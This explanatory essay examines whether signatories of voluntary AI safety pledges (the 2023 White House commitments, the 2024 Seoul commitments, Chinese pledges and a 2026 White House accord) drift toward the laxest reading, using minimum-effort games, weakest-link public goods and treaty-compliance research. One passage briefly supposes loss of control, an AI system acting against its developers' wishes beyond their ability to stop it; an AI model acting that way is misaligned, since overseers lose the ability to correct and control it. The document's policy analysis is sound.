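# Convergence of Voluntary AI Safety Commitments toward the Weakest Signatory's Interpretation

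## What have AI companies promised, and what would count as convergence on the weakest reading?

Since 2023, the companies that build advanced AI models have made a series of public safety promises. They signed some jointly, usually with a government as host, and wrote others individually. These promises are called voluntary commitments because no law requires companies to make them, and a company that signs a joint one is a signatory. Signatories have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and, in the extreme case, hold back a model whose risks they cannot control.

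AI companies mostly decide for themselves what their voluntary safety commitments require, so two companies can sign the same sentence and do quite different things under it. Downward convergence would mean that their readings grow more alike over time by moving toward the least demanding one, which is usually also the cheapest to follow.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argued in 2024 that companies can violate voluntary commitments "without serious repercussions". A reader's reply published under the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* called this an oversimplification, arguing that a company that abandons a promise looks untrustworthy to regulators and its own staff, and may face liability for deceptive advertising or misleading shareholders. But these consequences fall mainly on companies that openly abandon a promise. A company can avoid most of them by keeping the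 promise but interpreting it narrowly, so a drift in interpretation is harder to catch and punish than a breach.

### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

A frontier AI developer trains general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. (The signatories are a wider group, and include the chip maker Nvidia as well as IBM and Samsung.)

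Many of these companies have published a frontier safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. Most are based on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen safeguards such as misuse filters, access limits, monitoring and protection against model theft.

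OpenAI's policy on biological and chemical weapons shows how thresholds, tests and safeguards fit together. It is excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help must go beyond what the novice could have got from the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI's tests show that a model crosses this threshold, the company promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert devise a highly dangerous new threat. For such a model, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

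OpenAI judged that some of its models, before it added safeguards, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out such help, without waiting for proof of it, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 contributing experts. Another company could read "meaningful" or "sufficiently" more loosely and still say that it had kept to its framework.

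### The shared commitments, 2023 to 2026

The Biden White House announced the first of these commitments on 21 July 2023. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to let insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* names eight more companies that made similar promises in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, the month the White House published *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI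 Actions* (2024).

The September text, the first revision in this history, widened the July pledge. In July, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) took to mean more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compares a new model with the signatory's own most advanced one. The next model from a company some way behind OpenAI could therefore fall outside the July promises because it was weaker than GPT-4, but the September promises would cover it if it was more powerful than the company's previous best.

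The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea hosted. Sixteen companies signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks. The UK government stressed that, in extreme cases, they had also committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

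In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, led the effort. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) found that the wording was close to the Seoul text, and in places identical, which made direct inspiration seem likely. The Chinese signatories promised red-teaming, transparency and internal safety structures, and they went further than the Seoul group on data security and open-source models. They did not adopt the Seoul text's focus on red lines, meaning levels of risk that a company promises not to cross. Singer also notes that the alliance's 2019 and 2020 recommendations became a foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so voluntary commitments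 can later become the basis for binding rules.

The latest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to four layers of control over their frontier models: internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding. It creates no regulatory requirement, although the signatories acknowledged that it might one day make sense to write the steps into law (quoted in Webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*).

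Leaving the Chinese commitments aside, eleven companies have signed at least two of these pledges.

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul commitments | White House accord, 2026 | Own framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July | May 2024 | Signed | Yes |
| Google | July | May 2024 | Signed | Yes |
| Meta | July | May 2024 | Signed | Yes |
| OpenAI | July | May 2024 | Signed | Yes |
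| Nvidia | September | February 2025 | Signed | Yes |
| xAI | – | May 2024 | Signed | Yes |
| Amazon | July | May 2024 | – | Yes |
| Microsoft | July | May 2024 | – | Yes |
| Cohere | September | May 2024 | – | Yes |
| IBM | September | May 2024 | – | Summary of existing practices only |
| Inflection | July | May 2024 | – | No |

Only five companies have signed all three, so the signatories of 2023 and 2026 are partly different companies. A change in the average signatory between those years may reflect who joined and who stayed away.

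### How the Seoul commitments produced frameworks

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and the first company piloted one that September. In Seoul, sixteen companies each promised to publish one by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Most of what they signed calls for judgement, but any outsider can check whether a company published a document by a given date. When METR first compared such policies, in August 2024, after the Seoul summit, there were three. By December 2025 it counted twelve published policies.

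Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a frontier safety framework. Of the other eight, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six as having published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The promise clearly led some companies that had no framework to publish one, but not all signatories did.

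Companies also made later revisions because California and the European Union now have rules or codes that call for such documents. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The institute still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lack quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to decide.

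### Three points at which a commitment can weaken

A pledge can lose force during drafting. Each company whose signature the drafters want has some power over the text, and the version that everyone will sign may be the one that the most reluctant company can accept. The origins of the 2026 accord raise this suspicion. According to press reports collected in Stan (2026), *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea and circulated the draft before the White House lunch, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support for it. The accord has no penalties and no timeline. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. This does not prove that anyone weakened the text, which would take an earlier, stricter draft to show. The two companies could have abstained because the text was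 too strict or because it was too loose.

Each signatory has to decide what its commitment requires, and the twelve published frameworks already differ. By METR's count, all twelve include deployment safeguards, nine set capability thresholds (all but Naver's, Cohere's and Nvidia's), eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to testing that draws out a model's full abilities. Cohere and OpenAI both made the Seoul commitments, but Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, while OpenAI's covers weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

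The thresholds leave just as much room for interpretation. OpenAI and Meta use different baselines for marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, while Meta asks how far its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival had already released a model that gives the same help, OpenAI's baseline would not change, but Meta could argue that its own model no longer uniquely enables the scenario.

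A company can also rewrite its framework later. All twelve companies reserve the right to do so, for the sensible reason that knowledge of the risks is changing, and the Seoul signatories agreed to explain such changes in public. An update can strengthen or weaken a framework. Anthropic's policy went from version 2.2 in METR's comparison of December 2025 to version 3.1 in METR's *Published company policies* by June 2026. Between those versions, the company dropped a commitment to pause regardless of what other companies did, and the Future of Life Institute has urged it to reverse changes made in version 3.0.

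These three kinds of weakening leave different evidence. Weak drafting produces a single undemanding text and perhaps some discarded drafts. Loose interpretation appears as differences between companies at the same time. Rewriting leaves dated versions that can be compared. Convergence on the weakest *interpretation* has to happen after signing, so evidence of it should be in the frameworks and their revisions.

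### Three tests for downward convergence

A claim of downward convergence has to pass three tests. The differences between companies must narrow, they must narrow toward the weakest reading, and the order of events or the companies' stated reasons must indicate that the companies followed one another.

Suppose three companies could each be scored from 0 to 10 on how strictly they read a given promise, where 0 means the promise requires nothing. The invented scores below show why the first two tests must be used together.

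| What happens | Scores before | Scores after | Spread (highest minus lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies converge on the weakest reading | 9, 6, 3 | 4, 3, 3 | Falls from 6 to 1 |
| Companies converge on the strictest reading | 9, 6, 3 | 9, 8, 8 | Falls from 6 to 1 |
| Companies meet in the middle | 9, 6, 3 | 6, 6, 5 | Falls from 6 to 1 |
| All weaken by the same amount | 9, 6, 3 | 7, 4, 1 | Stays at 6 |
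| The pledge was weak from the start | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | Stays at 0 |

The first three rows are identical if one looks only at the spread, so a report that frameworks are "becoming more similar" does not show in which direction they moved. In the fourth row every company becomes laxer, which is bad for safety, but the strictest company stays as far ahead of the others as before. The last row, in which no company moved, is the one that critics of a weak pledge most often mistake for convergence. Something similar may apply to parts of the 2026 accord, because the six signatories already had several of the practices in place, as Deutscher (2026) observed in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. A pledge that asks companies for what they already do can be worth little, or can usefully set a minimum standard, without making any company laxer.

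Even a perfect match with the first row would not show why the companies cut back. Three companies might each do so independently because safeguards had become more expensive or because governments had stopped asking about them. The remedy in that case is to lower the cost or restore the pressure. If the strict companies cut back *because* the lax one did so without consequences, then raising the minimum standard for the laxest company would protect the standards of all the others, and the argument for a common legal minimum is much stronger. The same caution applies when companies expand their commitments. Five companies issued fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, and a shared deadline explains that without any imitation.

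Following a rival is the hardest of the three to establish. If the strictest company loosens its rules before any rival does, it was not following a rival's published rules. But a company that loosens its rules after a rival may have decided to do so independently and only announced it later. Stated reasons also help, but they are not fully reliable, because "our competitors do not do this" is a more respectable explanation than "this cost us too much", and a company that quietly copies a rival gives no reason at all. The best evidence would be a company using a competitor clause, a provision written in advance that makes its safeguards depend on what rival developers do, after an identifiable move by a rival.

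Each of these tests also needs the same companies and the same promise at both dates, and a measure of how strict a reading is. METR's counts record only whether a framework contains an element. They count both OpenAI and Meta as having capability thresholds, although the two companies measure a model's danger against different baselines. If Naver, Cohere and Nvidia added thresholds, the count would rise to twelve of twelve, whether those thresholds were low enough for their next model to reach or so high that no model would reach them for years.

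## Why might companies under a shared pledge settle at the level of the least careful?

A careful company can have good reason to match a careless one, even if every company would prefer that all of them were careful. Economists study this problem with the minimum-effort game, in which players each choose how much effort to make without consulting one another, and each player's reward depends partly on the lowest effort anyone chose. Rousseau described a simple version in 1755, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them do their part, but each could catch a rabbit alone. Under a safety pledge, effort would mean how strictly a company reads its promises. The lowest effort would matter to all the signatories if, for example, one company's disaster turned the public and regulators against the whole industry.

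Each player's payoff is

a × (lowest effort in the group) − b × (own effort) + a constant,

where a is greater than b. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran the best-known experiments on this game. They set a at $0.20, b at $0.10 and the constant at $0.60, and let players choose efforts from 1 to 7. The table shows some of the resulting payoffs.

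| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns only $0.10, having paid for six extra levels of effort that brought no benefit.

Suppose everyone has chosen 5, so each player earns $1.10. A player who moves up to 6 pays another $0.10, but the lowest effort is still 5, so the player's earnings fall to $1.00. A player who moves down to 4 saves $0.10 but loses $0.20 because the group's minimum falls, and so also earns $1.00. Nobody gains by moving alone, so 5 is a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of all seven levels, and a group can get stuck at any of them.

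All the players agree that 7 is the best of the seven choices, and none of them can gain by cheating on the others. Doubt about what the others will do stops them from choosing it. Choosing 1 pays $0.70 for certain. Choosing 7 pays $1.30 if everyone else does the same and $0.10 if even one player chooses 1, so it is better only if the chance that *all* the others choose 7 is above one half. With one other player, that player has to be more than 50% likely to choose 7. If the players choose independently, each of the others has to be more than 87% likely to choose 7 in a group of six, the number of signatories to the 2026 White House accord, and more than 96% likely in a group of twenty, the number of Seoul signatories. A Seoul signatory could therefore think each of its rivals 90% likely to be careful and still do better by doing the minimum.

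### What people did in the experiments

Van Huyck and his colleagues put undergraduates at Texas A&M University into groups of 14 to 16. The students could not talk to one another, and after each round the experimenters announced only the group's lowest effort. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford 1991) reports that first choices varied widely and then fell fast. By the tenth round, 72% of the students had dropped to 1, the lowest effort. When students played the same game in fixed pairs, 90% of them reached 7, the highest effort, within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairs every round, choices showed no clear trend. Small groups seem to have helped mainly when the same two people kept meeting and each could influence what the other did next.

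In another version, the experimenters made effort free by setting b to zero. Immediately, 84% of the students chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% of the same students were choosing 1 within five rounds. If this carries over to companies, a government that paid for safety testing would get more of it while it paid, but could not count on companies to keep testing as much after the payments stopped.

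The collapse also depended on the rule that tied everyone's reward to the lowest choice. Crawford reports a related game in which students earned more when the group's *median* effort was high and lost money for being far from it. Those groups settled at the first round's median, and almost all of them stayed there. So if regulators and the public judge the AI industry by its typical member, we have less reason to expect companies to sink to the level of the least careful, but also little reason to expect them to improve.

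Larger groups settle at much lower levels. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected results from several laboratories. By the fifth round, 86% of pairs had a minimum of 7, compared with 18% of groups of three. Of ten groups of six, eight had a minimum of 1 and none had a minimum above 3. Every group of eight or more had a minimum of 1.

Weber then asked how large groups outside the laboratory manage to cooperate, and suggested that they start small. In each session of his experiment, two people began playing and others joined, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew, until there were twelve. In nine sessions, the newcomers had seen the group's earlier results. When these groups reached twelve, three had a minimum of 7, three had a minimum of 1, and the others were at 3, 4 and 5. In three sessions, the newcomers had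 not seen the results, and all three groups had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. Five groups that started with twelve members also fell to 1. The sample is small, and if each session counts as one observation, the advantage over the groups that started large is only borderline significant (p of about 0.1). But no earlier experiment had produced a large group that held at 7 without talking.

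The White House pledge of 2023 grew a little like this, from seven companies to fifteen and then sixteen, and later signatories could see what earlier ones had promised. By contrast, sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments on the same day. The comparison is limited because AI companies talk to one another, publish their frameworks and hire one another's staff. But Weber notes that large groups have trouble coordinating even when they can communicate.

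### When the laxer company wins customers

In the minimum-effort game, a company that loosens its standards while the others hold theirs ends up worse off. That changes if customers move to whichever company is laxer, perhaps because its models come out sooner or refuse fewer requests. Suppose two companies have the payoffs above, and a company that is one level laxer than its rival takes $0.15 worth of the rival's business.

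| Company's payoff | Rival chooses 7 | Rival chooses 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Company chooses 7 | $1.30 | $0.95 |
| Company chooses 6 | $1.35 | $1.20 |

Whatever the rival does, 6 now pays better than 7, so both companies choose 6 and earn $1.20 each, when staying at 7 would have earned them $1.30. The same reasoning then takes them from 6 to 5 and eventually to 1. Each step is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Dropping one level from a shared standard costs a company $0.10 (a minus b), so the dilemma appears as soon as being laxer than its rival wins a company more than $0.10 worth of business. A fairly small change in customers' behaviour can therefore turn one game into the other.

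The two games need different remedies. A player in the minimum-effort game wants to be careful if they expect the others to be, so strengthening that expectation helps. *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (2011) reports that a credible instruction to play the best outcome ended coordination failure in groups whose members stayed together. In an experiment described in *Coordination (Games) in Organizations* (Organizations and Markets, 2006), Jordi Brandts and David Cooper got groups out of a bad equilibrium by raising the reward for coordinating, and large increases worked no better than small ones. A pledge, a published framework or a modest reward could work the same way.

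None of this is enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company gains by being lax even if it is certain that its rival will be strict. The payoffs have to change. Suppose a regulator fines any company $0.10 for choosing 6. A company whose rival chooses 7 now earns $1.25 by choosing 6 and $1.30 by choosing 7, so it prefers to be strict. But if it expects the rival to choose 6, it still does better by choosing 6 as well ($1.10 against $0.95). The fine has turned the dilemma into a coordination game, so adding a believable pledge may be enough to get both companies to choose 7. Without the pledge, only a fine above $0.25 would make 7 the better choice whatever the rival did.

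*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on game-theoretic scenarios, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, the simplest minimum-effort game. Both descriptions may apply to AI companies, in which case their incentives conflict, because a safeguard that delays a release sets a company back in the race.

Some companies may not think they face a dilemma at all. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), before accounting for the accumulating risk of disaster, two players who develop unsafely each earn 2 per round, while two who develop safely each earn 1. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can each expect 59, and two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Developing safely is therefore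 better for both only if the risk is above about 13%. Executives who think the risk is lower would expect a pledge to slow down to leave them worse off, so they would have a motive to read it loosely even if they trusted their rivals completely.

A company in the lead may also restrain itself without any agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady rate that neither controls. In one pattern of behaviour it analyses, the firm behind always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. When the two firms are level, both race if their capabilities are already too far ahead of safety research, and both pause otherwise. This is less gloomy than the prisoner's dilemma, but a leader that has paused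 may start racing again once its rival draws level.

### Which risks depend on the weakest company

If the least careful company sets everyone's benefit, as assumed so far, extra care by any other company is wasted. This holds for some AI risks but not others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which individual efforts can combine into a public good. The total can equal the sum of the efforts, the smallest effort, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain, or the largest effort, as when a community needs just one person to succeed. Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply a public good less in the weakest-link case than in the additive one, and more in the best-shot case. Someone who weakens a link also weakens the chain he depends on, whereas in the best-shot case everyone can wait for someone else to make the effort.

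Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these cases to computer security. When efforts add up, the member with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free ride. In the weakest-link case, the member with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone. If members' costs differ, adding members tends to make an additive system more reliable. It tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include a member with very high costs. A pledge with more signatories is therefore not necessarily safer.

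*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer, found that people rode free least in the weakest-link case and most in the best-shot case, which matches Hirshleifer's ranking. This result may differ from the collapse of van Huyck's large groups because Harrison and Hirshleifer had their players move in sequence. Varian shows that if one of two players moves first and the other can see the move, the only equilibrium in the weakest-link game is the best one available, because the first player knows that the second will match the move as far as its own interest allows. Seeing what others have done may matter more than the number of players, which is a point in favour of published frameworks.

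Misuse comes closest to the weakest-link case. A person who wants help with a weapon can go to whichever capable model has the poorest filters, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that one company's strong security offers limited protection if its competitors deploy systems that bad actors can exploit. But poor filters on a model too weak to help with a pathogen do not undo other companies' good ones, so relaxing filters to match a rival's avoids adding risk only under fairly narrow conditions. Similarly, a thief who would be content with any frontier model will try the worst-guarded company, but one who wants a particular company's best model has to get past that company's security.

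The total harm from ordinary accidents is mostly the sum of the harm from each company's products. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or an agent deletes a customer's files, the harm falls on the people using that product, so each company's care protects its own users whatever the others do. A company that loosens its safeguards against these accidents causes more of them, even if every rival is already less careful.

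Loss of control happens when an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. One such system might be enough for a catastrophe, so the outcome could depend on the least careful developer able to build one. But any one company could also find a method for keeping powerful systems under control, and if it shared the method, all of them could use it. This is the best-shot case, the one in which people contribute least.

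The scale of the danger does not necessarily make companies more careful, either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human, and finds that a catastrophe that would hit everyone drops out of each racer's decision. A company that compares building the system first with letting a rival build it first finds the same catastrophe on both sides of the comparison. This works only if the danger is equally great whoever wins. A company convinced that its own safeguards are better has a further reason to race, and a company that thinks its rival more careful has a reason to hold back. (I suspect that few companies are in that last position.)

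### Why the shared text may ask for little

The games explain why companies might interpret a pledge more loosely after they sign it. The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal explained why the text may be weak before anyone signs it. In a 1980 book on managing North-East Atlantic fisheries, he argued that when a measure needs the agreement of every significant party, and the parties don't trade it against other issues, they will together do no more than the least willing party accepts. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) lists the assumptions behind this law: decisions need unanimity, the parties choose rationally, and each cares only about its own gains.

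Underdal's law seems to fit a voluntary pledge, since nobody can make a company sign, but he later added that only parties indispensable to an agreement have a veto. The White House started its 2023 pledge with seven companies, so it did not have to write a text that every AI company would accept. A host who wants stricter terms can proceed without the most reluctant companies, but the pledge then won't cover them.

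*Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) gives some reason to think that starting with a small, strict group can work. In its experiment, players in a weakest-link game that rewarded larger groups could leave their group, and groups could merge. In most of the communities studied, small groups with high standards formed first, then grew large and won over players who had doubted at first. Whether companies left out of a pledge would want to join later depends on what membership is worth to them.

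Hovi and Sprinz also point out that a unanimity requirement can protect a strict rule once it exists. In 1996 and 1997, a group of governments led by Britain tried to limit the effects of rulings by the European Court of Justice. They failed because changing the treaties required every member state's consent. If an agreement stays in force until all its members agree to change it, the most ambitious member can block any weakening.

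The companies that signed the Seoul AI pledge carry out the common text through their own frameworks, and each can rewrite its framework without the others' consent. A reluctant company can weaken the common text if the host badly wants its signature, but a strict company cannot stop another from loosening its framework later. The law of the least ambitious programme predicts only that the pledge will start weak. Any later downward convergence would be possible because each company can amend its framework alone.

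If a pledge asks for little, companies will find it easy to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument about treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* Other scholars had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and his colleagues compared this to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that one district's orchestra makes as few mistakes as its neighbour's, despite cutting rehearsals by 75%. The rehearsals may be useless, or the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. They proposed judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

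They then worked out how much punishment a treaty needs, depending on how deep its cuts are. In their example, two states start with tariffs of 100%, and each can gain by cheating on an agreement to cut them. If one cheats, the other abandons the agreement for a set number of periods. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to support a 5% cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishment, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Even the threat of abandoning the agreement forever supports a cut of only about 37%.

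The historical record roughly matches what Downs and his colleagues expected. Most of the reductions in ozone-destroying chemicals, for instance, came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, and when trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, the new World Trade Organization gained stronger powers to punish violations. However, they also found deep arms control agreements with no enforcement provisions, including the treaty that removed intermediate-range nuclear missiles from Europe, and could not determine whether the collapse of the Soviet Union explained them.

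By this standard, perfect compliance with the 2026 White House accord would be weak evidence of safety, because its six signatories already followed several of its practices. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework was deeper, since only a few companies had one at the time, and some signatories plainly did not keep it. Downs and colleagues would predict this result for a deep promise without penalties, though a single case proves little.

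The scholars whom Downs and his colleagues criticised blamed most violations on vague wording and limited capacity, and recommended clearer rules, practical help and more transparency. Their view also applies to AI, where some of the differences between companies' frameworks may well be honest disagreements about what "meaningful" help with a weapon is. Companies can resolve those disagreements without the threat of fines. Downs and his colleagues accept that their argument "fizzles" if prisoner's dilemmas are rare in practice. Much therefore depends on whether companies win customers by being less careful.

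### Does it pay to be the strictest?

Some people think strictness benefits companies. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that greater transparency and better documentation of risk management could make frontier AI safer and also reduce developers' costs. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues instead that the market will probably push developers to invest too little in safety. Under the minimum-effort payoffs, if customers, staff or regulators rewarded each level of strictness with more than the $0.10 it costs, every company would gain by moving up whatever its rivals did, and all of them would end at 7. Students in the experiment behaved this way when effort was free, but stopped when the experimenters restored the cost.

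Customers will pay for safeguards that protect them. A bank that uses an AI model wants its data kept private and its agents kept from deleting records, so companies can, and probably do, compete on these safeguards. The bank gains much less from a filter that stops a stranger from making a virus, and it may dislike the filter if it also blocks harmless requests. Customers also have to be able to see how companies' safeguards differ, and few will compare the capability thresholds in twelve frameworks. Competition is therefore most likely to raise standards where a failure would hurt the buyer and be easy to notice, which is not the case for most of the severe risks that the Seoul commitments address.

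Skilled researchers are scarce, and some of them care a great deal about safety, so a lax company may find it harder to hire and keep them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recounts that in 2024 several prominent safety researchers, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, left leading laboratories and complained that commercial deadlines had taken precedence over safety. Their departures hurt the laboratories, but in the researchers' view the fear of losing them had not been enough to keep safety first. After they left, fewer insiders remained who would object the next time.

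A shared pledge can reduce the reputational reward for being careful. If every signatory gets the same credit for signing, the least careful company gains the most from joining, a problem called adverse selection, and the most careful company gains little from its extra effort. Unilateral commitments preserve more of that reward because only one company's name is attached to them, but that company can lose business to rivals that promise less.

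Expected regulation gives a company a more solid reason to be strict. If it believes the law will soon require a safeguard, adopting it now costs little extra, and rivals that waited will have to catch up in a hurry. It may also be able to shape the rule by showing that the safeguard is workable. A company that doubts the law will pass has less reason to act early and can sensibly wait. The five companies that expanded their frameworks did so as legal deadlines approached, which fits this argument, but they may only have been complying on time rather than competing to be the strictest. Better evidence would be companies going further than the coming law required, with rivals raising their own standards to keep up.

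## How much do the pledges leave to each company's reading?

The wording of the Seoul commitments leaves companies a good deal of room for interpretation, although it goes into some detail. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs. The preamble contains the only promise with a date, which is to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The numbered paragraphs set out how companies should handle severe risks.

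A footnote limits the commitments to frontier AI, so a company whose best model trails the leaders' could argue that they cover none of its models. On a stricter reading, the company promised a framework by signing, whether or not it had a model at the frontier. The signatories set up no body to settle the question, so the six that have published no framework do not have to show that the commitments exempt them.

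### Thresholds and the promise to stop

Paragraph II commits each company to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The company should explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples, and take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate".

On the strictest reading, a company agrees on a measurable threshold with its government and publishes its reasoning, and outsiders can check whether a model has crossed the threshold. On the loosest, the company decides that outside advice was not appropriate and defines its threshold as models that "substantially" raise the risk of mass casualties. Under another footnote, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which counts against such loose wording, but the company makes that assessment.

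The same footnote lets companies define thresholds by a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or where people will use the model. So Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, whose frameworks have no capability thresholds, have not necessarily broken paragraph II. But a company with a capability threshold has to act when a model does well enough on a test, while a company whose threshold is the risk left after safeguards can count its own safeguards before deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold.

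Under paragraph IV, a company may continue developing or deploying a model only if it assesses that the remaining risks will stay below its thresholds. In the extreme, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" when safeguards cannot keep the risks that low. On a strict reading, the company must stop as soon as a model crosses a threshold without adequate safeguards, and may not resume until it can show that the safeguards work. On a loose reading, it must stop only when adequate safeguards are impossible, and a company can nearly always believe that better ones are on the way.

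Suppose two companies each find that their model would give a novice dangerous help with a pathogen, and that their filters stop most attempts. One holds its model back until the filters improve. The other releases its model, reasoning that the remaining risk is tolerable because few novices would get past the filters and fewer still would succeed with what they learned. Both have a process and have followed it, and I doubt anyone could show from the pledge's text alone that the second company broke its word.

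Two further gaps weaken the promise to stop. The text does not define "deploy", so each company can decide whether using a model for its own research counts. The signatories also agreed that their approaches "may evolve", so a company about to cross a threshold can move it, provided it explains the change publicly.

### Publication and accountability

Companies promised in paragraph VII to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Even then, they should share the withheld details with trusted actors such as their home governments. A strict reader would expect a company to publish its test results, its reasons for judging a model safe and any departures from its framework, and to give a government the rest, while a company reading the paragraph loosely would publish the framework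 and treat most test results as commercially sensitive. Each company makes this judgment itself and has a commercial interest in the outcome.

The signatories also pledged to report publicly what their models can and cannot do. They set no deadline for these reports, so a company could publish one before a release or months after it.

Under Paragraph VI, a company should assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" for internal accountability. That could mean a named executive with a budget and the power to stop a release, or a committee with no fixed meeting schedule. Under Paragraph VIII, a company should explain how, "if at all", it involves governments, academics or the public in assessing its risks and its adherence to its framework, so a company that involves nobody can comply by saying so.

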